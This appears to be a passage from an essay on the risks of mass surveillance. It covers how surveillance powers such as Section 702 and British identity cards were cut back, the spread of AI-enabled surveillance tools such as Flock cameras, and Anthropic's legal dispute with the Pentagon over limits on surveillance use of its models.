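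The size of that effect is doubtful, though a small chilling effect seems likely and a large one is possible. Terrorism articles gain readers when terrorism is in the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing had happened two months before the leaks, so some decline was likely anyway. Penney left the article on Hamas out of part of his analysis because an earlier conflict in Gaza had caused a spike in its views. The less sensitive articles he used for comparison did not show the same break, but he could not see who the readers were or why they stayed away. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches in several countries, with a drop of only a few percent.

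In both studies of the leaks, people changed their behavior when they heard about the surveillance, years after the agencies had started collecting data. Secret programs may therefore discourage fewer people, but the public has no check on them. A compulsory tag could not be secret, so it would have the full chilling effect from the first day.

### How powers have been withdrawn

Democracies have also cut surveillance back, sometimes substantially. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 for conscription, national security and rationing. By 1950 officials had expanded the system much as the turnkey objection predicts, and 39 government agencies were using the records. That December a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost his case, but the judges criticized the use of a wartime law in peacetime, and a newly elected government abolished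 the cards in 1952.

| Power | Years in use | What led to the cut | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| British identity cards | 1939–52 | A court case, then an election | The health service kept the numbering system |
| COINTELPRO | 1956–71 | A burglary and the press, followed by a Senate inquiry | FBI domestic investigations under stricter guidelines |
| Bulk collection of US call records | 2001–15 | A leak, a court ruling and an expiry date | A narrower program, suspended in 2019 |
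| "Abouts" collection, which gathered messages that only mentioned a target | Until 2017 | Problems with compliance and pressure from the surveillance court | The rest of Section 702 |
| Section 702 | 2008–26 | An expiry date and distrust of the officials in charge | Collection under existing court orders until March 2027 |

The end of bulk telephone collection shows why it often takes more than one of a leak, a lawsuit and an expiring law to stop a surveillance program. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had monitored them. Four months later Snowden leaked an order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now sue over the collection of those records. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never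 authorized the program, a ruling that probably would not have happened without the leak. Congress could have taken much longer to respond, but the relevant law was about to expire, so it passed a replacement that left the records with the telephone companies.

The replacement program was narrower in law, but the NSA still collected 534 million call records under it in 2017 while pursuing 40 targets. In 2018 the agency deleted three years of records after finding that companies had sent some it had no right to receive, and in 2019 it shut the program down. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law reports that use of the business-records power behind these programs fell by nearly 90 percent within five years.

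Both telephone programs had produced little intelligence, so the agency lost little by giving them up. It has fought much harder to keep Section 702, which it finds useful. Officials would presumably treat the Panopticon the same way. People could argue for removing it if it failed to stop attacks, but the better it worked, the more reason every official would have to keep it.

### An expiry date that took effect

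Congress has attached an expiry date to Section 702 each time it renewed the law. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* points out that reform has usually happened at these deadlines. In 2026 Congress failed to agree on a renewal, and the law expired on June 12.

The disagreement was partly about who would hold the power. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Legislators who had accepted the system under other officials refused to renew it under Pulte, which is the kind of protection an expiry date is meant to provide when power changes hands.

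But the collection continued, because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March and the law lets such orders run until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that once those orders expire, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the person was working for a foreign power. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators had asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary".

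Congress may soon restore Section 702 of FISA. By November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden and other reformers insisted on a warrant requirement. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), negotiators had not settled by November 18 whether to add the renewal to the annual defense bill. The proposed warrant requirement would protect only Americans, so agencies could still search without a warrant for non-Americans, who would be most of the people monitored by a global system.

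### AI surveillance since 2025

AI has made it easier to use old records for new purposes. American immigration officers can now photograph someone on the street with the app Mobile Fortify, which compares the face with pictures the government collected largely at borders. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to share addresses with immigration officers, although many unauthorized immigrants had filed tax returns on the understanding that the information was confidential. The agency provided about 47,000 addresses before a federal judge blocked further transfers in November.

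Local systems have spread in a similar way. The company Flock Safety runs license plate cameras for thousands of American police departments, which can search one another's data. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had run searches on behalf of immigration agents, and that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 80,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. Some cities cancelled their contracts in response. In Evanston, Illinois, the company took down most of its cameras, put them back up without permission, and removed them again only after the city sent a legal demand.

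Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared Flock and IJOP with four other AI systems, from Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. They found that the systems in democracies and autocracies shared many of the features that help authoritarian rule, including police use of administrative data and human reviewers who did not do their job. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. They also argue that a fragmented system can be as dangerous as a central one, because each department, supplier and user can blame the others.

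Their six cases cannot show how often such systems lead to abuse, since they chose well-documented systems, and controversial systems attract the most documentation. But their point about fragmentation usefully corrects the turnkey image, in which one government builds a single surveillance system. Thousands of towns each bought a few cameras, and a sheriff in Texas could then search cameras across most of the country, though nobody had ever voted to build a national network for tracking cars.

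### A company with part of the key

AI developers now have some of the leverage Sanchez saw in the companies that helped the intelligence agencies. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The terms prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for "mass surveillance of Americans", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the defense department, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused the day before.

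The two sides disagreed less about present plans than about who should set limits on the military's use of AI. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement that the law had not kept up with the technology. He said the government can legally buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations from data brokers, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he is right, "any lawful use" would include much of what most people would call mass surveillance.

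In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the measures before her were "illegal and baseless" and amounted to unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to punish the company more widely for its refusal.

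On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk to its systems. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

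The refusal had some effect, since it turned a contract clause into a public argument about what the law permits. It probably could not have stopped a determined government. Within days of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance, but a company with fewer scruples could have taken the work, and a government could run an open-weight model without asking any developer. A firm that controls part of the technology needed for surveillance can delay its use and warn the public, provided that other firms don't supply the same thing.

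A supplier's leverage is also an odd safeguard for democracy. Voters can't remove Amodei, and another executive might use the same leverage for worse ends. The Pentagon has a fair point that elected officials should make such decisions. Republicans in Pettit's sense would want Congress to write the prohibition into law, so that it depended on neither a supplier's conscience nor a minister's.

### From weak systems to strong ones

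Every system described here is far weaker than the Panopticon, which makes it difficult to estimate the risk of a lasting tyranny from them. Suppose about 30 democracies have run modern intelligence agencies for 50 years each, and that none of those agencies' systems has helped to install one. That is 1,500 country-years without a case. By a standard statistical rule, the yearly risk is then probably below

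3 ÷ 1,500,

or 0.2 percent. Over 50 years, a yearly risk of 0.2 percent adds up to 9.5 percent. In the earlier invented example, surveillance averted a 7.7 percent chance of catastrophe over the same period. Even half a century without a disaster would therefore not show that the benefit was larger than the cost.

The count is also biased towards finding surveillance safe, because it leaves out any country that stopped being a democracy. It is a guide to a stronger system only if that system would be no more dangerous than past ones. There is some reason for optimism, because auditors can check electronic searches far more thoroughly than anyone checked the FBI's paper files in the 1960s. The recent fall in improper searches also suggests that such checks work when Congress insists on them.

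But the reversals depended on people the authorities could not see or could not stop in time. COINTELPRO became public because eight activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed its files to newspapers. The FBI put as many as 200 agents on the case but never solved it. Under the Panopticon, the burglars' tags would have recorded them planning the break-in. If the government had programmed the software to ignore every crime short of mass murder, the burglars would still have got away, but the officials they were trying to expose could have changed that setting.
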